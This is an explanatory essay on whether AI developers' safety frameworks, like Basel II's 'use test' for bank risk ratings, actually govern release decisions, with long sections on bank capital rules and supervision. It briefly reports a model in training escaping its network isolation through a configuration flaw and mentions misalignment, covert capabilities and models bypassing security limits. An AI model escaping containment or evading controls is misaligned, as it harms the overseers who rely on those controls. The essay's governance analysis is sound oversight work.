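# Requiring that AI developers' risk assessments actually govern their release decisions

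## Background on bank risk ratings and AI risk assessments

Banks and the developers of advanced AI systems both assess their own risks and show the results to outsiders. A bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default. Since Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, a bank with its supervisor's approval can use those estimates to calculate how much capital it must hold. An AI developer tests what a new model could help people do, judges whether its protections are good enough, and publishes an account of both. A finding of low risk benefits the firm that makes it, because the bank can hold less capital and the developer can release its model sooner or with fewer restrictions.

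Under a condition of approval that bank regulators call the use test, the risk estimates a bank shows its supervisor must also play an essential role in the bank's own decisions. The idea is not specific to lending, but whether it could work for AI developers depends a good deal on what bank risk ratings and AI risk assessments contain and when they are made.

### Bank capital and the price of a rating

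Most of the money a bank lends belongs to depositors and other creditors. Capital is roughly the part that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before creditors do. If a year's losses exceed the bank's profit and capital together, the bank is insolvent.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks should hold, which national authorities turn into law. The committee starts from the fact that some loans go bad every year and that a bank can forecast the average loss. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) calls this average the expected loss. Banks treat it as a cost of doing business and cover it through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside. Capital is meant to absorb losses in the occasional year that is far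 worse than average.

Three estimates describe the risk of a loan:

- Probability of default (PD) is the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. In practice the bank sorts borrowers into rating grades and attaches one PD to each grade.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would fail to recover after a default, once it has sold any collateral.
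- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that moment, including whatever it is likely to draw from an unused credit line.

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the amount owed at default by the probability of default within a year (PD) and the share of that amount the bank would lose (loss given default, or LGD). For a €1 million loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, the expected loss is €4,000 a year.

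Basel II gave banks two ways to calculate their capital requirements for credit risk. Under the standardised approach, they could rely on grades from outside rating agencies. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, an approved bank uses its own estimates. Every IRB bank estimates its own PDs, and banks on the advanced version also estimate LGD and EAD. This arrangement remains in the current rules, although the Basel Committee sets fixed values for some inputs in some cases.

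The Committee wrote the formula and a bank cannot alter it. What the bank controls is the inputs. Stripped of its statistics, the formula for a loan to a company looks like this:

capital per euro lent = LGD × (bad-year PD − PD) × maturity factor

The bad-year PD is the default rate expected in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula calculates it from the ordinary PD, using the Committee's assumption about how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. Subtracting the ordinary PD removes the expected loss, which the bank covers elsewhere. The maturity factor raises the charge for longer loans.

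Suppose the €1 million loan has two and a half years to run and the borrower is a company with annual sales of €50 million. The bank has to decide whether the borrower belongs in a grade with a PD of 1% or one with a PD of 0.5%.

| | PD of 1.00% | PD of 0.50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-year PD | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Bad-year loss, at an LGD of 40% | 5.61% | 3.91% |
| The same, less the expected loss | 5.21% | 3.71% |
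| Maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital per euro lent | 6.56% | 4.95% |
| Capital for the loan | €65,648 | €49,504 |

Regulators usually state the result as a risk weight, the share of a loan that counts towards the bank's risk-weighted total. The bank must hold capital equal to at least 8% of that total. For these two PDs, the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* gives risk weights of 82.06% and 61.88%, which yield exactly the sums in the bottom row. Basel II's original table, in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), assumed an LGD of 45% and gave 92.32% and 69.61%. In both tables, the better grade cuts the capital requirement by about a quarter.

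That is a saving of €16,144 in capital on one loan. The formula sets the capital for each loan without regard to the rest of the portfolio, so the savings add up, and a bank with €10 billion of such loans would free about €161 million. The Basel Committee acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise capital because doing so frees resources for profitable investment. It also says that it set the one-in-a-thousand standard so high partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. This margin helps against honest error but does much less against a bank that deliberately understates its PDs, since that bank still holds less capital than an honest competitor with the same borrowers.

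The shading won't show up quickly in the defaults either. Suppose a grade holds 200 borrowers and the true PD is 1%. The grade will average two defaults a year, but even if the borrowers default independently of one another, it will have one default or none in about four years out of ten, a result consistent with a PD of 0.5%.

The bank needs an accurate probability of default (PD) to decide whom to lend to and at what price. It could therefore use one PD internally and show the supervisor another. The use test addresses this worry, which the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) describes as an incentive to minimise capital when estimates are used only for regulation.

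### What an AI developer writes down

An AI developer has a safety framework but no equivalent of the capital formula. The framework is a published policy on how the developer assesses severe risks and how it will respond to particular results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies.

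Most frameworks rely on thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the developer is supposed to take a stated action. A model meets one of OpenAI's thresholds, which METR quotes, if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI rates such a model "High" and commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At its higher level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

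METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Where such a condition is missing, even an alarming assessment has no stated consequence for the release. Companies have since revised their policies, so these counts may be out of date.

Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Some compare the model's answers with those of human experts. Others, known as uplift trials, measure how much the model helps people without expertise carry out a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to draw out the model's full capabilities. The developer has something like the bank's choice between two grades,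 because a half-hearted test produces a lower score, which carries fewer obligations.

The developer then judges whether its safeguards, the measures that reduce a model's risk, are enough for the capabilities it has found. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a copy. The developer's risk assessment is its documented judgment of the severe risks and of the safeguards.

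Outsiders see the assessment mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's launch and describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report can cover several models, including some the public cannot use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on unreleased models and a long chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument in that chapter on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

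A supervisor can put a PD of 0.5% into a formula to get a sum in euros, and can later compare the PD with a count of defaults. AI risk ratings such as "unlikely" and "low" don't feed into a formula, and nobody intends to wait for a catastrophe to check them. The Basel Committee also fixed the formula for every IRB bank, whereas an AI developer writes its own thresholds, runs many of the tests, judges the result and can amend the policy.

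AI developers often amend their safety policies. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used it to classify a new model in September 2026. It may soon be replaced, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. By then OpenAI (2026) had also added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two documents may be consistent, but anyone checking the company would need to know which one its staff work from.

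### One model from training to release

Public release comes late in the sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Astra model, which the company was preparing for release at the start of September 2026, is used here as an example. OpenAI tightened its procedures during that year, so Astra may not have gone through the current version of every step.

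In the research stage, OpenAI's staff train, test and use a model inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with no live internet access. The company relies heavily on this containment and on monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's own behaviour. Evaluations begin during training. Astra's most important finding concerned cyberattacks. OpenAI first announced that the model might reach the Critical level, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security holes and devise attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, so such a finding affects how the company handles a model long before customers see it.

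Developers can also stop or delay training on safety grounds. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which a model in training got past its network isolation through a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks because it had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision.

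Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. OpenAI employees use the model for practical work, and IT之家 notes that they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A model that spent months in a sandbox can now leak data or bypass a security limit on live systems. The protections therefore rely more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls, and OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Anthropic's Risk Report describes a review that the company holds before internal deployment. Customers and the public have little way of observing internal deployment unless the developer chooses to disclose it.

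The last review comes before external deployment, when people outside the company gain access. The developer can release the model broadly, restrict some capabilities to selected users, add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Under many frameworks, developers continue to evaluate a model after release, since users may find abilities that the testers missed.

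OpenAI says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. This wording leaves open which determinations reach those bodies, and whether an unfavourable one would stop anything. Similarly, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI would write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report on its models, and that it planned to publish them with each launch. According to the article, both reports would "inform" deployment decisions, but a report can inform a decision without changing it.

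By the time an AI company publishes a system card at launch, it has already made most of the choices the card describes. The card reports test results and a judgment that the safeguards suffice, but it would look much the same if the company had settled on the release date first and written the judgment to fit. A bank's capital return has the same weakness, since it lists the same probabilities of default whether or not loan officers rely on them. An assessment governs a decision if a different result would have changed the decision under a rule fixed beforehand. Outsiders cannot tell from either document alone whether that was the case.

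## What Basel II's use test asks of a bank, and why

A capital return can't show whether a bank relies on its own estimates, so the Basel Committee made approval depend on how the bank uses them. Paragraph 444 of Basel II sets out this condition, called the use test, in five sentences. The Committee kept them almost word for word in its current standard, which took effect in January 2023.

### Paragraph 444, clause by clause

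In the first sentence, the Basel Committee requires that a bank's internal ratings and its default and loss estimates "play an essential role" in four functions:

- Credit approval is the decision whether to lend, how much, and who in the bank has the authority to agree.
- Risk management includes setting limits on lending and watching borrowers once they have the money.
- Internal capital allocation is the division of the bank's capital among its business lines, each of which then has to earn a return on its share.
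- Corporate governance concerns what the board and senior managers approve and see. Elsewhere in Basel II, the Committee requires reports to them to cover the spread of borrowers across grades, movements between grades, and actual default rates against the bank's forecasts.

The requirement applies to the numbers as well as the grades. On a plain reading, a bank would fail the use test if its loan officers used letter grades but the probabilities of default (PDs) attached to those grades appeared only in the capital return.

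In the second sentence, the Committee prohibits rating systems that a bank designs "exclusively for the purpose of qualifying for the IRB approach" and uses only for the capital formula. A bank could escape this prohibition by putting its ratings to a single token use, so the test depends mostly on the words "essential role" in the first sentence.

The Committee does, however, allow banks to use different estimates for capital and for some internal purposes, such as loan pricing. The capital formula uses the chance of default within one year, but a bank setting the interest rate on a five-year loan cares about all five years. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, the chance of default over the five years is about 4.9%, and the bank can consistently use the first figure for capital and the second for pricing.

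Under the last sentence, the bank must document any such difference and show its supervisor that the difference is reasonable, so the supervisor does not have to prove that anyone skewed the figures.

The Committee applied the same idea to overdue loans. Banks sometimes "re-age" a loan, meaning they reset the count of days overdue, for example after agreeing new terms with the borrower. If a bank still handles a re-aged loan much like other loans past the default cut-off, it must record the loan as in default for capital purposes, because its treatment of the loan is evidence of what it believes about the borrower.

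The EU (2013) made the test binding law in Article 144 of its Capital Requirements Regulation, and the UK kept the article after leaving the EU. A supervisor may approve a bank's use of the IRB approach only if the bank has shown that its ratings and estimates play an essential role in the functions Basel II lists. The EU added the bank's "decision-making process" to that list.

### Why the Committee gave up its list

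The Basel Committee had first proposed much more detailed rules. Its draft, *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), contained more than a dozen paragraphs on the use of ratings. Banks would have had to use PDs in pricing and link lending limits, and the amount each underwriter could approve, to the ratings. They would also have had to use ratings in setting reserves, analysing profitability and making their own assessment of how much capital they needed.

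The Basel Committee (2001) explained the list in a supporting paper. It did not want banks to develop rating systems "simply for IRB purposes", and it had observed that the best-run banks already relied on their ratings for many of the listed functions. It therefore proposed that each bank use one rating system for both capital and these functions.

A supervisor can check a list fairly easily, but a figure suited to the capital formula may be wrong for another purpose. Under the same draft, banks had to base each probability of default (PD) on a conservative view of the long-run average, whereas a bank pricing a loan at the start of a recession needs a view of the next few years. The PD only had to be a factor in the price, but a bank that followed the draft too literally would have priced loans badly to satisfy its supervisor.

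The Basel Committee's Newsletter No. 9, *The IRB Use Test* (2006), gives the official account of the change. The Committee described its earlier language as detailed and prescriptive, and the final paragraph 444 as more flexible because some divergence between regulatory and internal estimates is possible. It kept the ban on estimates that serve only the capital calculation. Because of this flexibility, supervisors often have to exercise "considerable judgement", as the Committee acknowledged.

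The newsletter also gives the fullest explanation of why internal use should matter. The Committee was concerned about neglect as well as the incentive to understate risk. If nobody in the bank relies on an estimate, nobody has much reason to keep it accurate and up to date, so it can become inaccurate even when no one intends to deceive the supervisor. The Committee expected that using the estimates in real decisions would create an "automatic incentive" to maintain the systems that produce them.

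### The four principles of Newsletter No. 9

The Basel Committee issued four principles, which it presented as help for banks and supervisors in interpreting paragraph 444, not as new requirements. In January 2026 it included all four in its consolidated guidelines as Principles 3 to 6, with very little change in wording.

Principle 1 puts the burden of proof on the bank, which must identify the processes in which its estimates play an essential role and supply evidence for each. It must also explain whether it uses an estimate directly, in a derived form or only in part. The bank can do most of this with existing documents, and the Committee did not ask for separate ones written for the test.

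Principle 2 contains the main idea. Internal use should matter enough to put "continuous pressure" on the quality of the estimates. The Basel Committee listed five situations that should worry a supervisor:

- The bank calculates the estimates solely for regulation, and its staff have little or no incentive to ensure their quality.
- The bank's own processes would probably miss a decline in their accuracy.
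- The bank bases them on less data, or worse data, than it uses for its internal figures.
- The bank has no process for improving them.
- The bank has used the freedom in the rules to design a rating system that gives artificially low capital requirements, at odds with how it measures risk internally.

In a bank that passes the use test, the supervisor should find evidence that people challenge the estimates. A loan officer who loses a good customer because of a poor grade has reason to dispute it, and a portfolio manager with heavy losses on highly rated loans has reason to complain that the grades were too generous. If no one has ever objected to a rating, that may be because no one's work depends on the ratings.

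These two complaints do not carry equal weight, though, because the loan officer objects before the loan is made and the portfolio manager only after it has failed, perhaps years later. A loan officer who wants a deal approved wants the borrower to have a low PD, which the bank also wants for its capital return. So internal use can push PD estimates too low. The Basel Committee addresses this outside the use test, by requiring that someone who does not directly stand to benefit from the loan complete or approve the rating, and that an independent unit oversee the rating system.

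Under Principle 3, a bank whose regulatory estimate differs from the figure it uses internally can reassure its supervisor by showing how the two are related. It helps if both come from the same data and IT systems, or if the bank uses similar models and quality checks for both. An error in one would then tend to show up in the other, and the staff who rely on the internal figure would have a reason to correct it.

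Under Principle 4, a supervisor gives more weight to uses that matter more to the bank. A rating that helps decide thousands of individual loans reassures the supervisor more than one that appears in an annual planning paper. The Committee named three broad areas where supervisors should be able to see the bank using its ratings and estimates: strategy and planning, the management of credit exposures, and reporting. It asked supervisors to judge the bank as a whole, so a shortfall in one process does not by itself mean the bank fails the test. It is more serious if the bank cannot convincingly explain differences between the estimates it uses to calculate capital and those it uses internally, because such differences cast doubt on whether its managers believe their own estimates.

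This overall judgment suits a large bank with many kinds of lending, but it also makes it easier for a weak bank to argue that it passes. A bank that ignores its ratings when it prices loans can point to its use of them in setting limits, monitoring loans and reporting to the board. The principles don't specify how many such uses make up for a missing one.

### Differences the Committee accepts

The Committee gave several examples of legitimate differences. Most arise because the capital rules prescribe something the bank would not otherwise choose.

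| Source of the difference | Figure for the capital calculation | Figure the bank may use internally |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Chance of default within one year | Chance of default over the life of the loan |
| Economic conditions | Loss given default in a downturn, where this is relevant | Loss given default in ordinary conditions |
| Regulatory floors | The estimate, or a fixed minimum if that is higher | The estimate before the minimum |
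| Definition of default | Borrower unlikely to pay, or more than 90 days overdue in most cases | The bank's own definition, perhaps with a different cut-off |
| Provisions | Loss as the capital rules define it | Loss as accounting rules define it |

Suppose the rules set a minimum probability of default, and a bank's own estimate for a very safe borrower is lower. The bank must use the minimum to calculate capital, but a sensible loan officer wouldn't use it to make lending decisions. The Committee therefore said that the use test generally applies to the estimate before the floor or any other regulatory adjustment.

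Accounting was an obstacle when the Basel Committee drafted these rules. The Committee noted in 2001 that several countries defined provisions mainly or only in terms of losses that had already occurred. A bank in one of those countries could not simply carry its forecast of future losses into its accounts, even if it trusted the forecast.

A bank can therefore properly use a separate internal estimate, meaning a figure it acts on that differs from the one it shows its supervisor, as long as the supervisor can get from one figure to the other by a known adjustment. The 1% and the 4.9% in the earlier example differ only in their time horizon, and anyone can redo the calculation. No such adjustment exists if a bank reports a one-year PD of 1% but prices the same borrower on a one-year PD of 2%, using the same definition of default.

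A supervisor can also learn from the direction of the gap between a bank's regulatory and internal figures. Downturn assumptions and floors raise the regulatory figure, as does the margin of conservatism, an allowance for error that the Basel Committee requires banks to add to their estimates. After adjusting for the time horizon and the definition of default, most legitimate reasons for a gap would make the regulatory figure the more cautious one. If it is consistently less cautious, the bank has a good deal to explain.

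### What makes a role essential

The Committee never defined "essential role" precisely, but the newsletter states that essential does not necessarily mean "exclusive or primary" in every process. A loan officer may consider the rating alongside the borrower's business plan and other information. Bank staff may also override a rating if the bank has rules on who may approve overrides and separately tracks how overridden ratings perform.

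The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking supervisor, went further in *The use test for internal ratings-based approaches under Basel II* (2006). It took an essential role to mean that information from the rating system has "a direct and observable influence on internal decision making". Ratings used only as auxiliary or reference information do not normally count.

Two banks might both show the borrower's rating on the front page of each loan file but use it differently. At the first, a junior officer may approve loans to borrowers in the top five grades, and anything lower goes to a committee. This bank can show that ratings directly influence its lending, since the grade determines who decides. At the second, officers read the rating and then decide based on their own analysis. They may take ratings seriously, but the bank would struggle to prove it, and under the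 HKMA's definition its ratings look like reference information.

Even the Hong Kong standard requires only that ratings influence decisions, not that they govern them under a rule fixed beforehand. A rating can influence every decision and still be outweighed by other considerations each time. The first bank in the example does have a rule fixed beforehand, but it determines only who decides, so the committee could still approve every loan that reaches it.

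The HKMA also had to decide how much use was enough to start with. It listed thirteen areas in which a bank might use its ratings, from credit approval and pricing to staff pay and IT systems. It regarded use in all of them as a valid long-term goal, but accepted that this would be difficult in the first years, because banks needed their resources to build and test the rating systems and their managers needed time to get used to the new concepts.

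The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) required a bank to use its ratings in at least three areas: credit approval, credit monitoring, and reporting to senior managers and the board. The bank also needed a definite plan to use them in most other areas where possible. The board or senior management had to approve the plan, and the HKMA had to agree to it. The HKMA wanted evidence in the form of written policies, a clear link between ratings and decisions, staff who could explain how they used the ratings, and regular internal audits.

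The phased approach is practical, and the plan gives the supervisor something definite to check later. But the three compulsory areas do not include pricing, so a Hong Kong bank could meet the initial minimum while using different figures to set interest rates. In pricing, an understated probability of default (PD) costs the bank money on every loan it makes. In monitoring and reporting, a wrong PD may lead to a late warning or a misleading chart, but the loss is less direct.

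### The experience test

Paragraph 445 adds an experience test, which requires a bank to have a credible record of using its ratings before it can calculate its capital requirement from them. For at least three years, the bank must have used a rating system broadly in line with the minimum requirements. Banks on the advanced approach must show the same for their estimates of loss given default and exposure at default.

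The Committee's stated reason was that ratings affect many parts of a bank, and putting them to use in all of them takes considerable time and effort. The test has another advantage, which the Committee did not mention. During those three years, a low PD does not yet reduce the bank's capital requirement, so the supervisor gets a record that the bank produced when it had less reason to understate its PDs. The advantage is only partial, because a bank that intends to apply knows that the supervisor will read the record and that low PDs will soon reduce its capital requirement.

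Requiring a fixed period of use could discourage banks from improving their systems, since any change might restart the period. The Committee avoided this by requiring only that the earlier system was "broadly" in line with the standards, and by stating that improvements do not make a bank non-compliant. This leaves the supervisor to decide when a system has changed so much that its earlier record of use no longer counts.

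The required period was also negotiable. The HKMA had proposed two years, but then found that several other supervisors meant to accept one year from banks on the foundation approach, the simpler version in which a bank estimates only PDs. A foreign bank's Hong Kong subsidiary could have faced a longer wait than its parent. Exempting only these subsidiaries would have put local banks at a disadvantage, so the HKMA cut the period to one year for every bank adopting the foundation approach between 2007 and 2009. It kept two years for the advanced approach. The HKMA made the change to match supervisors abroad, and no one had found that a year of experience was enough to judge a rating system.

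### The version for insurers

European insurance law has its own use test. Solvency II, the directive on insurers' capital and supervision (EU, 2009), lets insurers calculate their capital requirement with an internal model. This gives them more freedom than banks have under the IRB approach, where banks control only the inputs. Article 120 requires an insurer to show that it uses the model widely and that the model plays an important role in its system of governance, including its decisions and its allocation of capital.

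Unlike paragraph 444, EU law requires an insurer to calculate its regulatory capital requirement with the model about as often as it uses the model for other purposes. Without this rule, an insurer could run the model every week for its own managers and show the supervisor one convenient result a year. Article 120 also makes the insurer's board, or the equivalent body, responsible for keeping the model appropriate to the company's risks.

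A later EU regulation sets out the test in detail. Its nine conditions are listed in EIOPA's *Support of decision-making and integration with risk management*, a page in the online rulebook of the EU's insurance authority. The board must regularly discuss the model and its results. The insurer must use the model to assess any material effect of potential decisions on its risks. The model's results must also "trigger risk management actions where relevant". This condition comes closer than anything in paragraph 444 to requiring that assessments govern decisions.

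An insurer has to meet all nine conditions, whereas a bank can fall short in one process and still pass. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the phrase "where relevant" leaves the insurer and its supervisor to decide which results should have led to action. A stricter version would require the insurer to specify in advance which results would lead to which actions.

### How far use removes the incentive to understate

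The Basel Committee argued that using risk estimates internally discourages banks from understating them. A small model makes this argument more precise. Its equation and numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the Committee or from bank data.

A bank knows that a borrower's true PD is p and reports a PD of r. It chooses r to make the following cost as small as possible:

c·r + s·m·(p − r)²

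The first term is the cost of capital, which falls by c for every percentage point the bank takes off the reported PD. The second is the cost of bad decisions. If the bank acts on a PD that is too low, it charges some borrowers too little and lends to others it should have refused. Here m is how expensive such mispricing is, and s is the share of the bank's decisions that use the reported PD, while the rest use the true PD. Because the error is squared, small errors cost little, but the cost rises steeply as they grow.

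The bank keeps lowering r until the capital it would save by a further small cut, c, equals the extra cost of mispricing, 2sm(p − r). The understatement is therefore:

p − r = c / (2sm)

If c = 0.4 and m = 0.5, with costs in arbitrary units, and a borrower's true PD is 2%, an honest report would cost the bank 0.80.

| Share of decisions that use the reported PD | Reported PD | Understatement, in percentage points | Capital cost | Mispricing cost | Total cost |
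|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

When the bank uses the reported PD for every decision, it understates the risk by 0.4 percentage points. When it uses the figure for only a quarter of its decisions, it understates the risk by 1.6 percentage points. If it used the figure for no decisions, it would report the lowest PD the rules allowed.

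Some understatement remains even at full use because a small understatement loses the bank very little through mispricing. Reporting a probability of default 0.1 points below the bank's honest estimate saves 0.04 in capital and costs 0.005 in mispricing. The bank would report the exact truth only if it were indifferent to capital or lost an unlimited amount from mispricing.

The last column of the table helps explain why the Committee required banks to use their reported figures as a condition of approval instead of leaving the choice to them. A bank's total cost is lowest when it uses the reported figure least. Without this requirement, it would prefer to keep an accurate PD for its own decisions and report a flattering one to its supervisor, unless running two rating systems cost more than it saved. The equation also supports Principle 4, because doubling the consequence of the uses (m)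 reduces the understatement exactly as much as doubling their number. Hong Kong's three compulsory areas out of thirteen are a little under a quarter by count, but this fraction is a poor guide to s because credit approval matters far more to a bank than most of the other areas.

This result assumes that small errors in a PD lose the bank little money. If each tenth of a percentage point of understatement, starting with the first, cost the bank the same amount in bad decisions, then using the PD widely enough inside the bank would make honesty the cheapest choice and eliminate understatement. That could happen when a loan's PD is at the boundary between approval and refusal. Most loans are not that close, and a bank can be slightly wrong about them without noticing. For ordinary lending, then, internal use should reduce understatement but not eliminate it, so a supervisor who has confirmed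 that a bank uses its ratings still has a reason to check whether its PDs are too low.

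## How bank supervisors check the use of ratings, and what loan data show

To check whether a bank uses its ratings, supervisors mostly read the bank's own documents and question its staff. Finding out whether the probabilities of default (PDs) are too low requires comparing them with actual defaults, and ideally with the prices the bank charges. Three economists did this for German banks whose rating systems supervisors had already approved, and found that the PDs were too low.

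### What EU supervisors must examine

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* made the check a binding procedure in the EU. Supervisors follow it when a bank first applies to use the IRB approach, when the bank makes a material change to a rating system, and in regular reviews afterwards. The Commission wanted supervisors across the EU to work the same way, so it required them to use ten methods for the use test and let them decide whether to use others.

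The regulation lists the material but mostly leaves supervisors to interpret it. The right-hand column suggests what they could learn from each item.

| What the supervisor must examine | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Internal policies and procedures | Where the bank tells its staff to use ratings |
| Minutes of the board and of credit-risk committees | Whether anyone discussed the rating before deciding |
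| Delegated lending powers and credit manuals | Whether a worse grade sends a loan to someone more senior |
| Approvals and rejections, including exceptions, overrides, unrated loans and cut-off points | Whether decisions follow the ratings, and how often staff depart from them |
| Policies on restructuring loans | Whether a worse rating changes how the bank treats a struggling borrower |
| Regular credit-risk reports | Whether managers see the ratings |
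| The bank's own calculation and allocation of capital | Whether it uses the same estimates when no regulator sets the formula |
| Audit findings, and progress in correcting faults | Whether the bank's own auditors caught staff ignoring ratings |
| Interviews with staff and senior managers, or written statements from them | Whether the people who use the ratings can explain them |

The data on approvals and rejections are probably the most useful of these. A loan book contains only the loans a bank made, so it can't show whether a poor rating ever led the bank to refuse one. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse borrowers below grade 6, and 200 of its last 1,000 applicants fell below that grade. If the bank refused 190 of them and recorded its reasons for accepting the other ten, the cut-off affected its decisions. If it accepted 120 of the 200, and about the same share of applicants with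 better grades, its staff were ignoring the policy.

Minutes are weaker evidence because the people who write them know that a supervisor may read them. The Commission requires supervisors to check that a bank's minutes are consistent with its written description of how it makes decisions, which should expose a committee that never met or never saw the ratings. But a committee can still record that it "considered the rating" of a loan it had already agreed to make. In an interview, a supervisor can ask a loan officer to explain a particular case, but the regulation also accepts written statements, which a bank can prepare with its lawyers.

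After reading all this, the supervisor must be satisfied that the number of unrated loans and outdated ratings is immaterial. It must also be satisfied that ratings and estimates play an important role when the bank approves, rejects, restructures or renews a loan, sets lending policy, and monitors borrowers. The supervisor must then assess their role in how the bank estimates the capital it needs, allocates that capital, and reports to managers. As under Basel II, the bank must document and justify any differences between its regulatory and internal estimates.

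Pricing is not on the compulsory list, but if a bank uses its ratings to set interest rates, the supervisor must assess how much this contributes to passing the test. Supervisors may read the bank's pricing policies, its pay policy, the minutes of its remuneration committee and its analysis of which loans earn enough for their risk. The Commission made such methods optional so that supervisors could adapt their work to the bank and to their own resources.

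This flexibility has a drawback, because pay and prices are good evidence of a bank's real incentives. A bank may tell loan officers in its credit manual to take ratings seriously, but if their bonuses depend on how much they lend, they have a reason to want better ratings. A pricing policy describes how the bank means to set interest rates but doesn't list the rates it charged.

To pass the experience test, the bank needs three years of reports from monitoring, validation (the bank's independent testing of its models) and internal audit. The Commission expects these reports to show that the rating system gradually improved and that staff and managers came to understand its weaknesses, so three years without a correction would look odd.

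### Overrides and exceptions

A loan officer may know something that the rating model does not take into account, such as that a borrower has just lost its largest customer. The Commission allows for such knowledge but wants a record of its effects. It uses "override" for a human judgment that changes the rating or an input to the rating system, and "exception" for a lending decision that departs from the bank's credit policy. Both are overrides in the broader sense of a documented departure based on human judgment.

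If staff override a borrower's rating, moving it from a grade with a probability of default (PD) of 1% to one with a PD of 0.5%, they cut the capital requirement by about a quarter. If they instead keep the rating and make an exception to the bank's lending policy, the capital return still contains the higher PD, and the exception shows that the rating did not determine the decision. An override can hide this, because the decision appears to follow the changed rating.

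Supervisors must check that the bank has done the following:

- It has a written policy on the permitted grounds for overrides, their maximum extent, and the stages of the rating process at which staff may make them.
- Staff justify each override by reference to those grounds and record the justification.
- The bank keeps full information from before and after each override.
- It regularly analyses how overridden loans performed, including the results of each member of staff who made overrides, and managers at a suitable level take account of the findings.
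- It monitors the number of overrides and the reasons for them, and these do not point to a significant weakness in the model.

Each bank, not the Commission, sets the maximum extent. One bank might let staff move a borrower by one grade, and only because of news that arrived after the latest accounts. An officer who moved a borrower by two grades, or who gave only "valued customer" as the reason, would break that policy. Another bank might allow three grades, and its supervisor would have to judge whether that was reasonable.

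The bank needs to keep the model's original rating so that it can later check whether that rating or the staff's was more accurate. Suppose staff move 1,000 borrowers from a grade with a PD of 2% to one with a PD of 1%. About 10 of these borrowers should default within a year if the staff were right, and about 20 if the model was, a difference the bank can usually detect.

Judging one officer is much harder. If borrowers default independently, an officer who made 50 such overrides would have about a 61% chance of seeing no defaults in a year if the overrides were right, and still about a 36% chance if they were all wrong. The bank would need several years of results to say much about most officers.

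The Commission expects that lending staff will tend to give ratings that are too favourable. Like the Basel Committee, it wants someone independent of the lending to approve ratings. It also requires the senior managers responsible for lending and for approving ratings to report to different board members, and it bars banks from tying the pay of those who approve ratings to lending. For retail loans, computers usually assign the ratings, and these conditions apply when someone overrides them.

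A large number of overrides may mean that the model leaves out important information, in which case the bank should improve the model. A small number is not necessarily reassuring, because an officer who wants a better rating can fail to enter an unfavourable fact. The model then produces a low PD, and there is no override to record.

### Hong Kong's audit trail and the ECB's guide

The HKMA expects four kinds of evidence from a bank: policies, a link between ratings and decisions, staff who can explain that link, and audits. Senior managers or the board must approve the policies, and the bank must show the link separately for each use, in a form that internal auditors can review.

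With this evidence, an auditor can pick a loan at random, look up its grade, find the rule for that grade, read the decision and ask the responsible officer about it. The EU's list covers more material, but Hong Kong more directly requires a link between a particular rating and a particular decision. The weakness is that auditors compare the bank's practice with rules the bank wrote itself, so a bank with lenient rules can pass the audit.

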